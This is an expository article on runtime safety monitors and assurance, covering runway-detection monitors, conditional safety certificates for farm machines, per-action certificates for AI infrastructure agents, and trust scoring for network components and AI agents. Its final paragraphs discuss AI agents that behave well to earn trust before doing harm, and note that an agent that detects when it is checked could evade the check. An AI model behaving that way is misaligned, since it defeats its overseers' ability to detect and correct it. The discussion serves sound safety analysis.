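The researchers counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered, rather than the usual 50%. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. The researchers measured the errors a monitor caught (safety gain), the errors it let through (residual hazard) and the correct answers it rejected (availability cost), all as shares of the whole test set.

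The last column of the following table, calculated from the study's figures, gives the network's error rate on the images that the guidance software would still receive.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
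| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the network's errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, because each addresses a different threat and their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains.

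The last column is less encouraging. The three monitors together rejected 41% of all images and caught 9.7 percentage points of error, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught 8.2. The network was wrong on more than one in six of the images that passed. Adding the input monitor to the other two led to many more rejections without making the network any more reliable on the accepted images.

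The stated domain was also a poor guide to where this network fails. The network was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the approach cone and 20% of those inside, so a guidance program would gain very little by treating "inside the domain" as a sign of a correct answer. The domain monitor still has a use, because nobody has promised that the system will work outside the cone.

A second test used damaged copies of the same 2,212 images. The researchers changed the brightness or added defocus blur, frosted blur, fog or random noise, each at three severity levels. They left the position data unchanged, so the domain monitor could not detect the damage. Fog is outside the domain by the study's definition, but the monitor could not apply that condition without weather data.

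The results for the other two monitors varied greatly, as these examples show.

| Damage (level) | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct answers rejected | Error monitor: errors caught | Error monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (1) | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Fog (3) | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur (2) | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
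| Noise (1) | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise (3) | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The input monitor caught every error on noisy images, but only because it rejected virtually all of those images. At the lowest level of noise, the network was still right about two times in three. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare in practice, so rejecting every damaged image makes little difference over a year of flying. The more serious problem, then, is that the monitor also rejected about 19% of the network's correct answers on undamaged images.

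Frosted blur exposed the opposite weakness in the input monitor. At the middle level of blur, the network's error rate almost doubled, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as for undamaged ones. The blur apparently had little effect on the monitor's four measurements.

The error monitor was least effective when the network made the most errors. At the highest noise level, the network was wrong on more than four images in five, and the monitor rejected about one in eight. One possible reason is that the monitor examines the numbers behind each reported box, and there is no box when the network reports no runway.

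Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much of the system's output for use in safety-critical systems. They test each image separately, so their results don't show how the rejections would be spread over a landing. Guidance software might be able to continue through isolated missing frames using its last position estimate and motion sensors, but this would be much harder if the same number of rejections came in one long gap.

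### When departures are rare

The network was wrong on about a fifth of the test images, so even a mediocre monitor had many errors to find. Departures from the intended conditions should be far less common in service, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms would probably be false.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of departures and gives a false alarm on 5% of normal frames, and one frame in 10,000 is a departure. A million frames then contain 100 departures, of which the monitor catches 95. It also gives 49,995 false alarms on the other 999,900 frames. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are correct.

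An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second covers the last 3 nautical miles in about 80 seconds. At ten frames a second and a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor would give about 40 false alarms in every normal approach. If each alarm made the aircraft abandon the landing, it would never land. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be right.

Pooling several frames can help because fog and a dirty lens last much longer than a tenth of a second. Suppose the system divides the video into groups of five frames and raises an alarm only if the monitor flags at least four of the five. If the monitor's mistakes are independent from frame to frame, the catch rate rises to 97.7% and the false alarm rate falls to 0.003%, or about one false alarm in 210 approaches. Pooling delays the alarm by half a second, in which the aircraft flies 35 metres.

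Most alarms could still be false. If a departure from the design conditions typically lasts for a whole approach, departures that affect one frame in 10,000 also affect one approach in 10,000. The system would then disrupt about 47 normal approaches for each one with a real problem.

The assumption that frames are independent also overstates the benefit of pooling. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a pale runway that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next. If all five frames always gave the same result, pooling them would be no better than using one.

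The system could gather more varied evidence by using frames taken two seconds apart. Five of them span eight seconds and 560 metres, about a tenth of the approach. Meanwhile, the guidance software either keeps using a position that may be wrong or stops using the network before the monitor has reached a decision. A short disturbance, such as a flash of glare lasting one or two seconds, could begin and end between frames and never trigger the alarm.

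More refined methods use overlapping windows, so they can reach a decision at each new frame. Hodge and colleagues describe a method by Kaur and colleagues that runs several statistical tests on a sliding window of data and combines the results into one value. Hodge and colleagues observe that most detection techniques ignore time. They also recommend monitoring over periods of different lengths, because the lights in a warehouse can fail instantly while the plants around a farm robot change over weeks.

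### Limits on detecting the unfamiliar

Better algorithms cannot remove every detection error. Suppose familiar inputs follow a probability distribution *P*, unfamiliar ones follow *Q*, and a detector flags every input in some set *A*. Its false alarm rate is *P*(*A*) and its catch rate is *Q*(*A*). The difference between these rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, which is the largest such difference over all possible sets.

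For example, suppose half of the unfamiliar inputs have the same distribution as familiar ones in everything the detector can measure. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags 5% of that half and at best all of the other half, so it catches at most 52.5% of unfamiliar inputs. More training data cannot raise this limit, but a new sensor might if it measures something that distinguishes the first half from familiar inputs.

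A second limit is that the designers do not know *Q* when they build the detector. A useful detector must accept most familiar inputs, and a new kind of input may fall inside the region it accepts. Frosted blur nearly did in the runway study. Designers can add examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training data, but Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors trained this way may detect those kinds well and others poorly.

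Designers therefore have to assume something about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones, so the monitor has its own φ. Christensen and colleagues chose not to draw their boundary with neural networks, partly because a learned detector would also need a stated domain.

In their review, Hodge and colleagues treat out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as one necessary part of monitoring. They say monitors should also track the sensors, the surroundings, the model's outputs and whether the safety argument still holds. They ask developers to set numerical targets, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, because developers can't test whether a system meets a requirement for "a robust OOD detector".

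In one comparison the review cites, no scoring method was best across all datasets and models. In another, 20 detection algorithms became clearly less accurate when the training data contained wrong labels. According to the review, common ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, such as combining the predictions of several models, are insufficient for most safety-critical use during operation.

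An alarm is useful only if the system has a suitable response. Hodge and colleagues note that a blurred road sign and an entirely new sign may call for different actions, so a single "unfamiliar" signal may not give the relying system enough information. Some systems can hand control to a person. But Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) explain in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that a vehicle at Level 4 on SAE's scale of driving automation must deal with a failure inside its domain without relying on an immediate human response.

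### A closed lane on an open freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, reached the limits of their domain while in service in 2026. In June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 had driven into freeway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). It had paused freeway rides in May, but the problem returned after it resumed them later in the year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to the company. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series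 Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them. Removing freeways from the domain is easy to enforce because the planned route shows whether a trip uses one. Excluding only closed lanes would require the cars to recognise closures, which they had failed to do.

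## Farm machines that exchange safety guarantees

Farm machines often have to work in combinations that no company has tested, unlike a driverless taxi, which comes from one company that can test the whole vehicle before offering rides. A farmer may buy a tractor and a round baler (which rolls cut hay or straw into bales) from different makers, then couple them for the first time in a field.

Tractor Implement Management (TIM) lets a baler control the tractor that pulls it by sending commands for speed, steering, the hydraulic valves and the power take-off, a rotating shaft that drives the baler. *Round baler controls tractor* (2020), a press release from the baler maker Krone, describes the cycle. When the bale chamber is full, the tractor stops, the baler wraps the bale in net, and the rear door opens to unload it.

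The tractor acts on the baler's commands, and the baler can unload safely only if the tractor really has stopped. A fault in either machine could make the tractor accelerate or steer by itself, or start the power take-off while somebody is standing beside it.

Two manufacturers can analyse their machines together. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) reports that the TIM products on the market at the time of writing worked only in pairs that had been analysed this way. This approach cannot cover the whole market. With 40 tractor models and 25 balers there are 1,000 pairs, and a choice of ten add-on sensors raises that to 10,000 combinations.

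### Certificates with conditions

An ordinary safety certificate covers a system that assessors have examined as a whole. Schneider and Trapp's group developed the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, for systems that are complete only once their parts are connected in the field. Each machine carries a software-readable file listing several guarantees it might be able to give. Each guarantee has two kinds of conditions: demands, which are guarantees that another machine must supply, and runtime evidence, which is the result of a check during use, such as a self-test or a temperature reading.

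Before a machine goes on sale, safety experts examine the argument for every guarantee and must show that the guarantee holds whenever its conditions are met. In the field, the machines only have to check which conditions are true and combine the results with "and" and "or".

Guarantees also have an integrity level, which indicates how much confidence a user can have in them. In farm machinery these levels are letters, and d is stricter than c. For a tractor that might start moving by itself from standstill, Schneider and colleagues put the required level at d near housing, where bystanders are more often close to the machine, and c elsewhere. They give the baler three guarantees:

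1. Full automation anywhere.
2. Full automation only in certain areas.
3. A default that always holds, with no automatic steering and no automatic start from standstill.

Suppose the tractor has two separate mechanisms to stop it from starting by itself. It can guarantee level d when both work and level c when only one does. The baler's first guarantee requires level d from the tractor. Its second requires level c, plus evidence from satellite positioning and a map showing that no houses are nearby.

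The farmer couples the machines in a remote field. The software evaluates the tractor's certificate first, because that certificate depends on no other machine. The result is level d, so the baler's first guarantee holds and baling starts. Later, one of the tractor's two mechanisms fails its self-test. The tractor's guarantee drops to level c and the baler's first guarantee no longer holds, but the second does, so automatic baling can continue. In the afternoon, the farmer moves to a field beside a village. The map check fails as well, which leaves only the default, and the farmer has to steer.

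*Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) describes the procedure in more detail. The software checks the guarantees from best to worst and stops at the first one whose conditions are true. It repeats the evaluation whenever the combination of machines changes, and it can monitor some evidence continuously. A certificate can also contain conditions that apply to every guarantee except the default. For Trapp's baler, both machines must comply with ISOBUS, the communication standard for farm machinery, the baler must pass a self-check, and the two machines must pass a test that they work together. His default is weaker than the one above because it offers no safety assurance.

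*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) works through a numerical example in which two trucks drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the first truck, and software controls the speed of the second using the speed that the first reports. The minimum gap is the distance the second truck needs to stop, including the distance it covers during its reaction time, minus the first truck's braking distance. The braking distance is *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the first truck's speed and *b* its deceleration.

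The first truck guarantees that its reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high, as long as its separate wheel and engine measurements both work. If the wheel measurement fails, it can guarantee only that the reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high. The second truck then switches to a weaker guarantee of its own, with a longer gap. At a reported 80 km/h, the second truck's software must now allow for a true speed of 76 km/h rather than 78. With the paper's upper limit of 9.81 m/s² for the first truck's braking, this adds about 1.2 metres to the gap. If the engine measurement fails too, the trucks can no longer drive as a pair.

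Without the certificates, the designers would always have had to assume the worst case, so the trucks would have driven 1.2 metres further apart even when both measurements were working.

### When two contracts fit together

In the theory behind these certificates, each component has a contract, a pair (*A*, *G*) in which the assumption *A* implies the guarantee *G*, just as φ implied ψ for the heating controller. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) gives preconditions and postconditions as an example of this assume-guarantee style. These were the subject of the dispute after the Ariane 5 accident. A contract for a whole machine can cover physical quantities as well as the inputs of a routine.

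In an invented example with a tractor and a baler, the tractor guarantees that it will come to a standstill within 3 seconds of a stop command, on the assumption that no command asks for more than 12 km/h. The baler never sends a command above 10 km/h. It opens its rear door 4 seconds after the stop command, so it guarantees that the door opens only at standstill, on the assumption that the tractor stops within 4 seconds.

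The two contracts are compatible because each machine's guarantees imply the other's assumptions: 10 is below 12, and 3 is below 4. This argument would be circular if the baler kept to its speed limit only when the tractor stopped in time, and the tractor stopped in time only when the baler kept to its limit. It is not circular here because the baler's speed limit is unconditional.

Suppose the farmer replaces the tractor. A component with contract (*A*′, *G*′) can replace one with contract (*A*, *G*) in any setting if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, meaning that *A* implies *A*′ and, whenever *A* holds, *G*′ implies *G*.

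| Tractor | Highest speed command it accepts | Stops within | Works with this baler | Can replace the original in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 km/h | 3 s | yes | – |
| B | 15 km/h | 2.5 s | yes | yes |
| C | 8 km/h | 2 s | no | no |
| D | 15 km/h | 3.5 s | yes | no |

Tractor C has the best brakes but is unsuitable, because the baler may send a command for 10 km/h. Tractor D works with this baler but would fail with one whose door opens after 3.2 seconds. So a dealer who knows only that D worked on one farm can't recommend it as a general replacement.

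*Overture*, a 2022 handbook from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where much of this research takes place, gives the rules its software uses to match guarantees with demands. A guarantee and a demand must concern the same type of service and the same kind of quantity. If the quantity is a number, the software compares ranges, and which range must contain the other depends on what the number means. A guaranteed stopping time of 0 to 3 seconds meets a demand for 0 to 4 seconds because the first range lies inside the second. But for the time an area will stay free of people, the guaranteed range must contain the demanded one.

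If an engineer chose the wrong direction for the stopping time, the program would reject a tractor that stops in 3 seconds and accept one that takes 5. The software also tracks units, which protects against mix-ups such as a weather service switching to Fahrenheit. It arranges the machines in a graph without loops to prevent circular arguments.

### Identities for components

A conditional certificate contains the conclusion of a safety argument but leaves out most of the argument. In the 2015 paper, Schneider and colleagues proposed a larger record called a digital dependability identity. It would contain everything that describes how dependable a component is: the requirements, the argument that the component meets them, and the supporting evidence, such as an analysis of how faults spread. The maker would create it during design, issue it with the product and keep it up to date for the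 product's lifetime.

The identity is mainly used in supply chains, where a company that builds trains or cars must combine safety information from suppliers that use different tools. A common format would let software merge the suppliers' records and identify which parts of the safety argument a design change affects. Makers could also consult a central registry to check whether a new product would work safely with machines already in use. Schneider and colleagues called the conditional certificate an "embryonic" version of the identity that covers only safety.

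Most of what followed has been research software and demonstrations. Schneider and Trapp (2011) had already shown how to turn the certificates into models that machines can evaluate while running. DEIS, a European Union project, then developed the identities, including the truck example of 2020. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos built a tool that generates a runtime monitor from a certificate and tried it on a manufacturing case with a robot. As of the 2022 handbook, the certificates were still not fully integrated into the identity format.

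The handbook's example is a robot that takes parts from boxes while a person works at the same bench. A laser scanner watches the area around it. At an assumed approach speed of 1.6 metres a second, a scanner whose zone extends 0.8 metres beyond the minimum can guarantee the robot half a second before anyone arrives. Network delays reduce this time, so a delay of 0.2 seconds would leave 0.3 seconds. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.2 from reduced speed, it would then have to work at reduced speed.

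The monitor treats a missing value as a failed check. It also takes a majority vote over several recent readings, like the pooling of video frames in the runway example. The generated program has about 150 lines of fixed code and ten more for each element of the certificate, which is short enough for a person to review in full.

### What the farm machinery industry adopted

The industry chose a simpler certificate. *Aef's New Tractor Implement Management Landing Page Is Informative, User-friendly* reports that Tractor Implement Management (TIM) launched in 2019 as the first function to use standardised, certified communication between tractors and implements. AEF, the industry foundation behind TIM, tests each product against common rules. Krone announced in January 2020 that it was the first maker of round balers to pass.

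According to AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*, a product that has passed the test carries a digital certificate. When a farmer first connects two machines, each checks that the other's certificate is valid, and they agree on a shared key. The machines check this key each time the farmer starts the combination, and TIM works only if the check succeeds.

Certification solves much of the problem of unknown partners. If every product passes the same test, 40 tractors and 25 balers need 65 tests rather than one for each of the 1,000 possible pairs. But the certificate records a test done before the sale, so it doesn't change when a sensor fails or the farmer moves to a field beside a village. Any response to such changes has to come from the machines' other software. AEF's role is to provide a framework for compatibility, and it makes manufacturers alone responsible for the safety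 of their products.

Conditional certificates would add the missing information about present conditions, but they require much more agreement between companies. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) wrote that their institute had been studying and applying the certificates for over ten years, but they still listed among the significant obstacles the shared formats and protocols that machines would need.

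### A vocabulary fixed in advance

Conditional certificates work with partners that were unknown at design time, but only for kinds of condition that someone had already anticipated. Both machines need the same names for services, properties and units, which a standards body has to define first. Trapp acknowledges that the certificates cannot safely integrate systems that follow different standards.

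Suppose the tractor stops within 3 seconds on level ground but needs 5 on a steep, wet hillside. If the baler opens its door after 4 seconds, the tractor will still be moving on the hillside. If the standard has no term for slope, the tractor's certificate cannot make the stopping time depend on it, so the guarantee can be false even when every condition in both files is true.

Reich and colleagues' approach lets designers either measure a condition during use or assume its worst value and justify that assumption. A careful maker would therefore guarantee 5 seconds everywhere, and the baler's demand would fail before anyone started work. The farmer would lose automatic unloading on flat fields but would be safe on the hill. This only helps if somebody considered hillsides. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's navigation unit wrongly believed they had covered the range of values that mattered.

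In 2024 Schneider and colleagues also described the method as sorting an unknown context into variants that engineers have foreseen. They argued that this already allows more flexibility and better performance than assuming a fixed worst case, and suggested that later versions could calculate with probabilities. These might better handle a sensor that is 90% likely to be working, but would still need a name for what the sensor measures.

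The certificates must also be correct. Trapp includes a check that accredited authorities issued them, and independent experts are supposed to examine the evidence for each guarantee beforehand. But an accredited assessor can make a mistake, and the partner machine cannot detect it, because the version of the identity that machines use in the field contains only the guarantees and their conditions, not the evidence. Leaving out the evidence keeps the evaluation simple and protects trade secrets.

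Runtime evidence can fail too. Trapp requires engineers to certify each check to the same integrity level as the guarantee it supports, so a sensor certified to a lower level can't support a strict guarantee. One check uses a map to find out whether houses are near. The 2015 paper notes that this check would itself have to be safe, but only assumes that it can be. If the map was made before a nearby playground opened, the check would give the wrong answer even if every component worked.

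The researchers point out that two machines with correct certificates can still be unsafe together, so they make one program responsible for the whole combination. In the farm example, this is the baling application. Its maker has to analyse the hazards of the complete pair and turn every outside cause of those hazards into a demand or a check.

One such check tests whether two services are independent, so that one can serve as a backup for the other. Each machine lists the services that its services depend on, and the software follows these lists through all the machines, looking for a shared entry. This would find two speed readings that come from the same sensor. But Trapp suggests naming services by device, so two identical units running the same faulty program would have different names. Ariane 5's two navigation units would have passed as independent unless the lists also included shared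 software.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, June 2026) applies certificates to AI agents that manage computer infrastructure. A farm machine's certificate covers the machine, but an agent based on a language model may behave differently each time, so its behavior is hard to guarantee in advance. He and Yu treat the agent as untrusted and certify each action it proposes.

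The agent has no passwords or keys of its own. Suppose it wants to open a network port to fix an outage. A program turns the proposal into a structured contract that names the target, the conditions before and after the change, and how to undo it. Another program collects evidence, such as the incident ticket and the present network settings, and calculates a digital fingerprint of it. The system then scores the possible consequences:

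*R* = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*,

where *B* is how much the action could affect, *P* the extra privileges it needs, *D* the sensitivity of the data, *I* how hard it is to reverse and *U* the uncertainty. Engineers choose the weights by replaying past incidents.

The score and the organisation's policies determine which approvals a proposal needs. A simple restart may need only an automatic policy check, while a firewall change needs approval from a group of validators (separate reviewing programs) and from a human. The system prohibits some actions, such as deleting audit logs, whatever the evidence. If the proposal passes, the system signs a certificate for that contract, tied to the evidence and valid for a limited time.

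A separate program, the broker, has the power to act. Just before execution, it checks the signature, the time limit and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. It also compares the target's current state with the evidence behind the approval, because an assumption that was true at approval can be false a few minutes later. If somebody has changed the network settings in the meantime, the broker does not act.

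He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 contracts: 200 for cloud infrastructure, 150 for software releases and 150 for data management. Three engineers had labelled each one with the correct decision and approval route. The researchers ran the full set five times, making 2,500 admission attempts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Agreement with the experts on the approval route | 96.8% |
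| Reduction in human approvals, compared with sending everything to a person | 68.2% |
| Median time for a policy check alone | 1.84 ms |
| Median time with validators | 185 ms |
| Median time for the broker's check | 0.15 ms |
| Time for a revocation to reach the brokers (95th percentile) | 12.4 ms |

The delays are short enough for most administrative work, although they exclude any time spent waiting for a person. If the 0.4% safety figure is a share of all attempts, it means ten unsafe admissions. These could be the same two contracts in each of the five runs, which would be too few to show which kinds of action the system misjudges. At that rate, an organisation whose agents propose 10,000 such actions a day would see about 40 unsafe admissions.

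The test ran on one workstation, with simulated target systems and recorded or artificial evidence. He and Yu describe the results as preliminary and dependent on the workload. They list simpler designs for comparison, including one without revocation, but report measurements only for the full system, so the figures don't show how much each part contributes to safety.

The design shares some weaknesses with the farm certificates. He and Yu acknowledge that an authorised source can sign false evidence, that stale or incomplete data can lead the system to approve an action based on assumptions that no longer hold, and that the score may be too low when it leaves out a hidden dependency. They recommend introducing the system gradually, starting with high-consequence areas such as access rights and network policy.

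## A mobile network that scores its own components

The farm machines' certificates show only whether a guarantee holds. Other systems calculate a trust score from evidence, and one program relies on another while the score stays above a threshold. A recent design uses such scores in mobile phone networks, where software increasingly configures and repairs other software without a person approving each step.

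### From a record to a number

In 1994 the computer scientist Stephen Marsh published an early formal treatment of trust between programs. He expressed trust as a number from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, which he thought involves no judgement and so isn't really trust. The number also depended on the situation. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

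In Marsh's scheme, an agent multiplies its general trust in the other party by the usefulness and the importance of the situation. It cooperates if the result is above a threshold:

risk / (competence + general trust) × importance.

Suppose Marsh's general trust in his brother is 0.8, and the journey's usefulness and importance are both 0.9. His trust for the journey is then about 0.65, whether his brother drives a car or flies a plane. For the car, with a risk of 0.2 and a competence of 0.8, the threshold is 0.11, so he accepts the lift. For the plane, with a risk of 1 and a competence of 0, the threshold is 1.125, which is higher than any possible trust value.

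Later systems calculated the number from a record of results. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use the formula

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2),

where *r* is the number of good outcomes and *s* the number of bad ones. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. A party with no record gets 0.5.

The system can also give older results less weight, by multiplying the weight of all earlier results by a constant each time a new one arrives. With a constant of 0.9, the score of a component that succeeds 98 times and then fails every time drops below 0.5 after seven failures, instead of the 99 needed when all results count equally. But the combined weight of all results then never exceeds that of ten new ones, so even a component that never fails cannot score above 0.92.

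Forgetting doesn't help when a program pools results from different contexts. Suppose a network component has handled 998 requests correctly on one interface and then fails the first four on a new one. The pooled score is 999/1,004, or 0.995, but the score for the new interface alone is 1/6, or 0.17.

Jøsang and Ismail describe a fraud that worked similarly. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, and two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. The beta system can give more weight to ratings from expensive sales, which would have made cheap sales less useful for preparing the fraud. But this only works if the designer knows in advance that price is the difference that matters.

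### The contexts of a network component

*Context-Aware Trust Management for Autonomous Networks* (Cho, Abdelrazek and El Malki, 2026) proposes keeping a separate trust score for each context. Its framework is for the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio to the rest of the network. Two kinds of program, distributed units and central units, do much of the radio access network's work and can run on shared servers. Automatic control programs need information about which of these units are reliable.

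Checking a unit's identity is not enough, because authentication gives no evidence about the algorithms that control the device. Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) make this point about connected robots and vehicles in *How Physicality Enables Trust*.

Cho and colleagues divide contexts into two groups. The asset context covers the servers, the software containers on them and the network units. The services context covers each standard interface, such as F1 between a distributed and a central unit, along with the procedures that use it. It also includes support services such as certificate and configuration management. The framework separates the groups because a program may have good reason to rely on a service but not on the server underneath it, or the other way round.

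These contexts describe a component's surroundings and connections, but not what somebody uses its output for. If an operator started using a unit's traffic measurements for a task that required more accuracy, all the scores could stay the same, just as the weather forecast stayed the same when the owner connected it to the greenhouse.

The evidence consists of security measurements in four groups:

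- attacks and suspicious behaviour
- secure configuration, including how many systems have the latest patches
- known vulnerabilities and how quickly engineers fix them
- the attack surface, such as unidentified devices and newly added equipment.

The framework converts each measurement to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and scores a context by taking a weighted average of the converted values. A high score indicates that a component is well protected, not that its output is correct. Ariane 5's navigation unit could have scored well by these measures until seconds before it shut down, since nobody had attacked it or tampered with its software.

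Cho and colleagues present a design but report no tests of it. They suggest trying it next on a real or simulated network, with attacks such as signalling storms, which flood a unit with control messages. They leave the choice of weights and the exact measurement methods to later studies.

### What an average hides

The overall score of a component is a weighted average of its context scores. Suppose a unit has scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 in three contexts, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its overall score is

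0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82.

A control program that checks only that the overall score is at least 0.80 will accept this unit, even though it is failing badly in one context. The framework avoids this mistake in its own decisions by comparing each of the three scores with its own threshold.

However, the same problem can occur within a single context. If nine equally weighted measurements are perfect and the tenth, for exploitable vulnerabilities, is 0, the context scores 0.9. Cho and colleagues describe a context as only as trustworthy as its weakest relevant aspects, weighted by importance, but their formula lets strong aspects make up for a weak one. The decision rule does not compare individual measurements with a limit.

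To check for outliers before it acts, the framework also compares a component's current overall score with the average of its recent ones. If the difference reaches a set tolerance, it evaluates the component again. This protects the component from a drastic response to a single bad reading, but delays the response to a real attack.

Cho and colleagues expect the check to catch gradual decline too, but a moving average is poor at this. Suppose the overall score falls by 0.01 in every cycle and the reference is the average of the previous ten scores. The reference then stays 0.055 above the current score, so with a tolerance of 0.1, the score could fall from 0.95 to 0.45 over 50 cycles without triggering the check.

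### A threshold that follows the score

The threshold in this framework moves, which affects whether a slowly declining score eventually falls below it. The threshold rises by a small step when the present score and the recent average are both above it, and falls by the same step when both are below it. It stays the same when the present score equals it.

Suppose a component is stuck at 0.62, the threshold starts at 0.80, and each step is 0.05.

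| Cycle | Threshold | Result | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | fails | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | fails | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | fails | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.65 | fails | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | passes | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.65 | fails | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.60 | passes | 0.65 |

After four failures the component passes, although it has not improved. The threshold then rises again, so the component fails in the sixth cycle, passes in the seventh, and keeps alternating as long as its score stays at 0.62.

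A good component has the opposite problem. If its score holds at 0.95, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95 in three cycles and stays there. If the score then slips to 0.93, the component fails, while the one at 0.62 passes every second time. The threshold therefore tests whether a component is doing as well as usual rather than whether it is good enough.

Cho and colleagues lower the threshold to keep critical services running. If a unit serves thousands of phones, shutting it down because of a poor security score may do more harm than letting it run while engineers fix the problem. They describe the reduction as conditional and want thresholds to account for possible damage, including harm to people and financial losses. But their simple rule contains no term for damage and no lower limit except zero. In Marsh's formula, by contrast, greater risk raises the threshold.

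An operator may have a reason to keep a component running without having a reason to trust it. The operator could leave the threshold at 0.80 and record an exception, so that the component keeps running but the record would show other programs that it has failed. Alternatively, the operator could set a fixed minimum threshold for each context.

When a context fails, the framework responds only in that context. For example, control programs might stop relying on a unit's configuration service but continue to use its F1 interface, which is much less disruptive than removing the whole unit. In a less reassuring example from the paper, if a critical unit can't meet its threshold while using the strongest encryption, which takes the most computing power, the framework may switch it to a weaker algorithm. Cho and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off.

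A limited response also assumes that the contexts are separate. If the failing context is the server, an attacker who controls it may be able to interfere with every service running on it, even those with good scores.

### Averages and weakest links

According to SecurityWeek, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two ways to decide whether to grant access. A system can require a program to meet every criterion, or it can add up weighted evidence and grant access if the total is high enough. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) combines the two for groups of AI agents, where more trust helps agents complete tasks but also makes them easier to exploit.

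The system calculates the overall score with a power mean. It raises each score to a power *p*, takes the weighted average and raises the result to the power 1/*p*. If *p* is negative, low scores have the most influence, and as *p* falls further the result approaches the lowest score. For the mobile unit with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, lowering *p* moves the overall score closer to 0.30.

| Method | Overall score |
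|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.82 |
| Power mean, *p* = −1 | 0.66 |
| Power mean, *p* = −6 | 0.39 |
| Weakest link | 0.30 |

With *p* = −6, the value Nipu and colleagues use in their simulation, the unit clearly fails a threshold of 0.80. The score still depends on the weights. If the failing context had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.2, with the other two sharing the rest, the score would be 0.64.

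A strict weakest-link rule ignores the weights and so avoids this problem, but it is sensitive to false readings. If a component has 20 contexts and each has an independent 2% chance of a wrongly low score in any cycle, at least one score will be wrong in about a third of cycles. Stopping the whole component each time would be intolerable in a mobile network, which is a good argument for limiting the response to one context.

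Nipu and colleagues also account for dependence between scores. They give each agent five: for the accuracy of its knowledge, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. Some of these are prerequisites for others. If score *T* depends on a prerequisite with score *K*, the system replaces *T* with

*T* × (1 − *C* × (1 − *K*)),

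where *C* is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1.

The same formula could deal with the compromised server. If the server scores 0.30 and a service on it scores 0.95, full dependence (*C* = 1) reduces the service's score to 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.29. With *C* = 0.5, it would be 0.62. The engineers have to know about the dependence beforehand, because the system does not detect it.

An agent receives a permission only if its overall score and every score that the permission requires are above their thresholds. The system repeats the check at each step and withdraws the permission if any of these scores falls too low. The people who deploy the agents set the thresholds, which, unlike those in the mobile framework, do not drift towards the agents' scores.

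The design is meant to stop an agent that behaves well until it has earned enough trust and then does harm. Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent loses its high-risk permissions if its accuracy score falls low enough, even if it behaves agreeably. The proof assumes that some check can detect the loss of accuracy, so an agent that can tell when it is being checked, and answers correctly only then, would keep its score.

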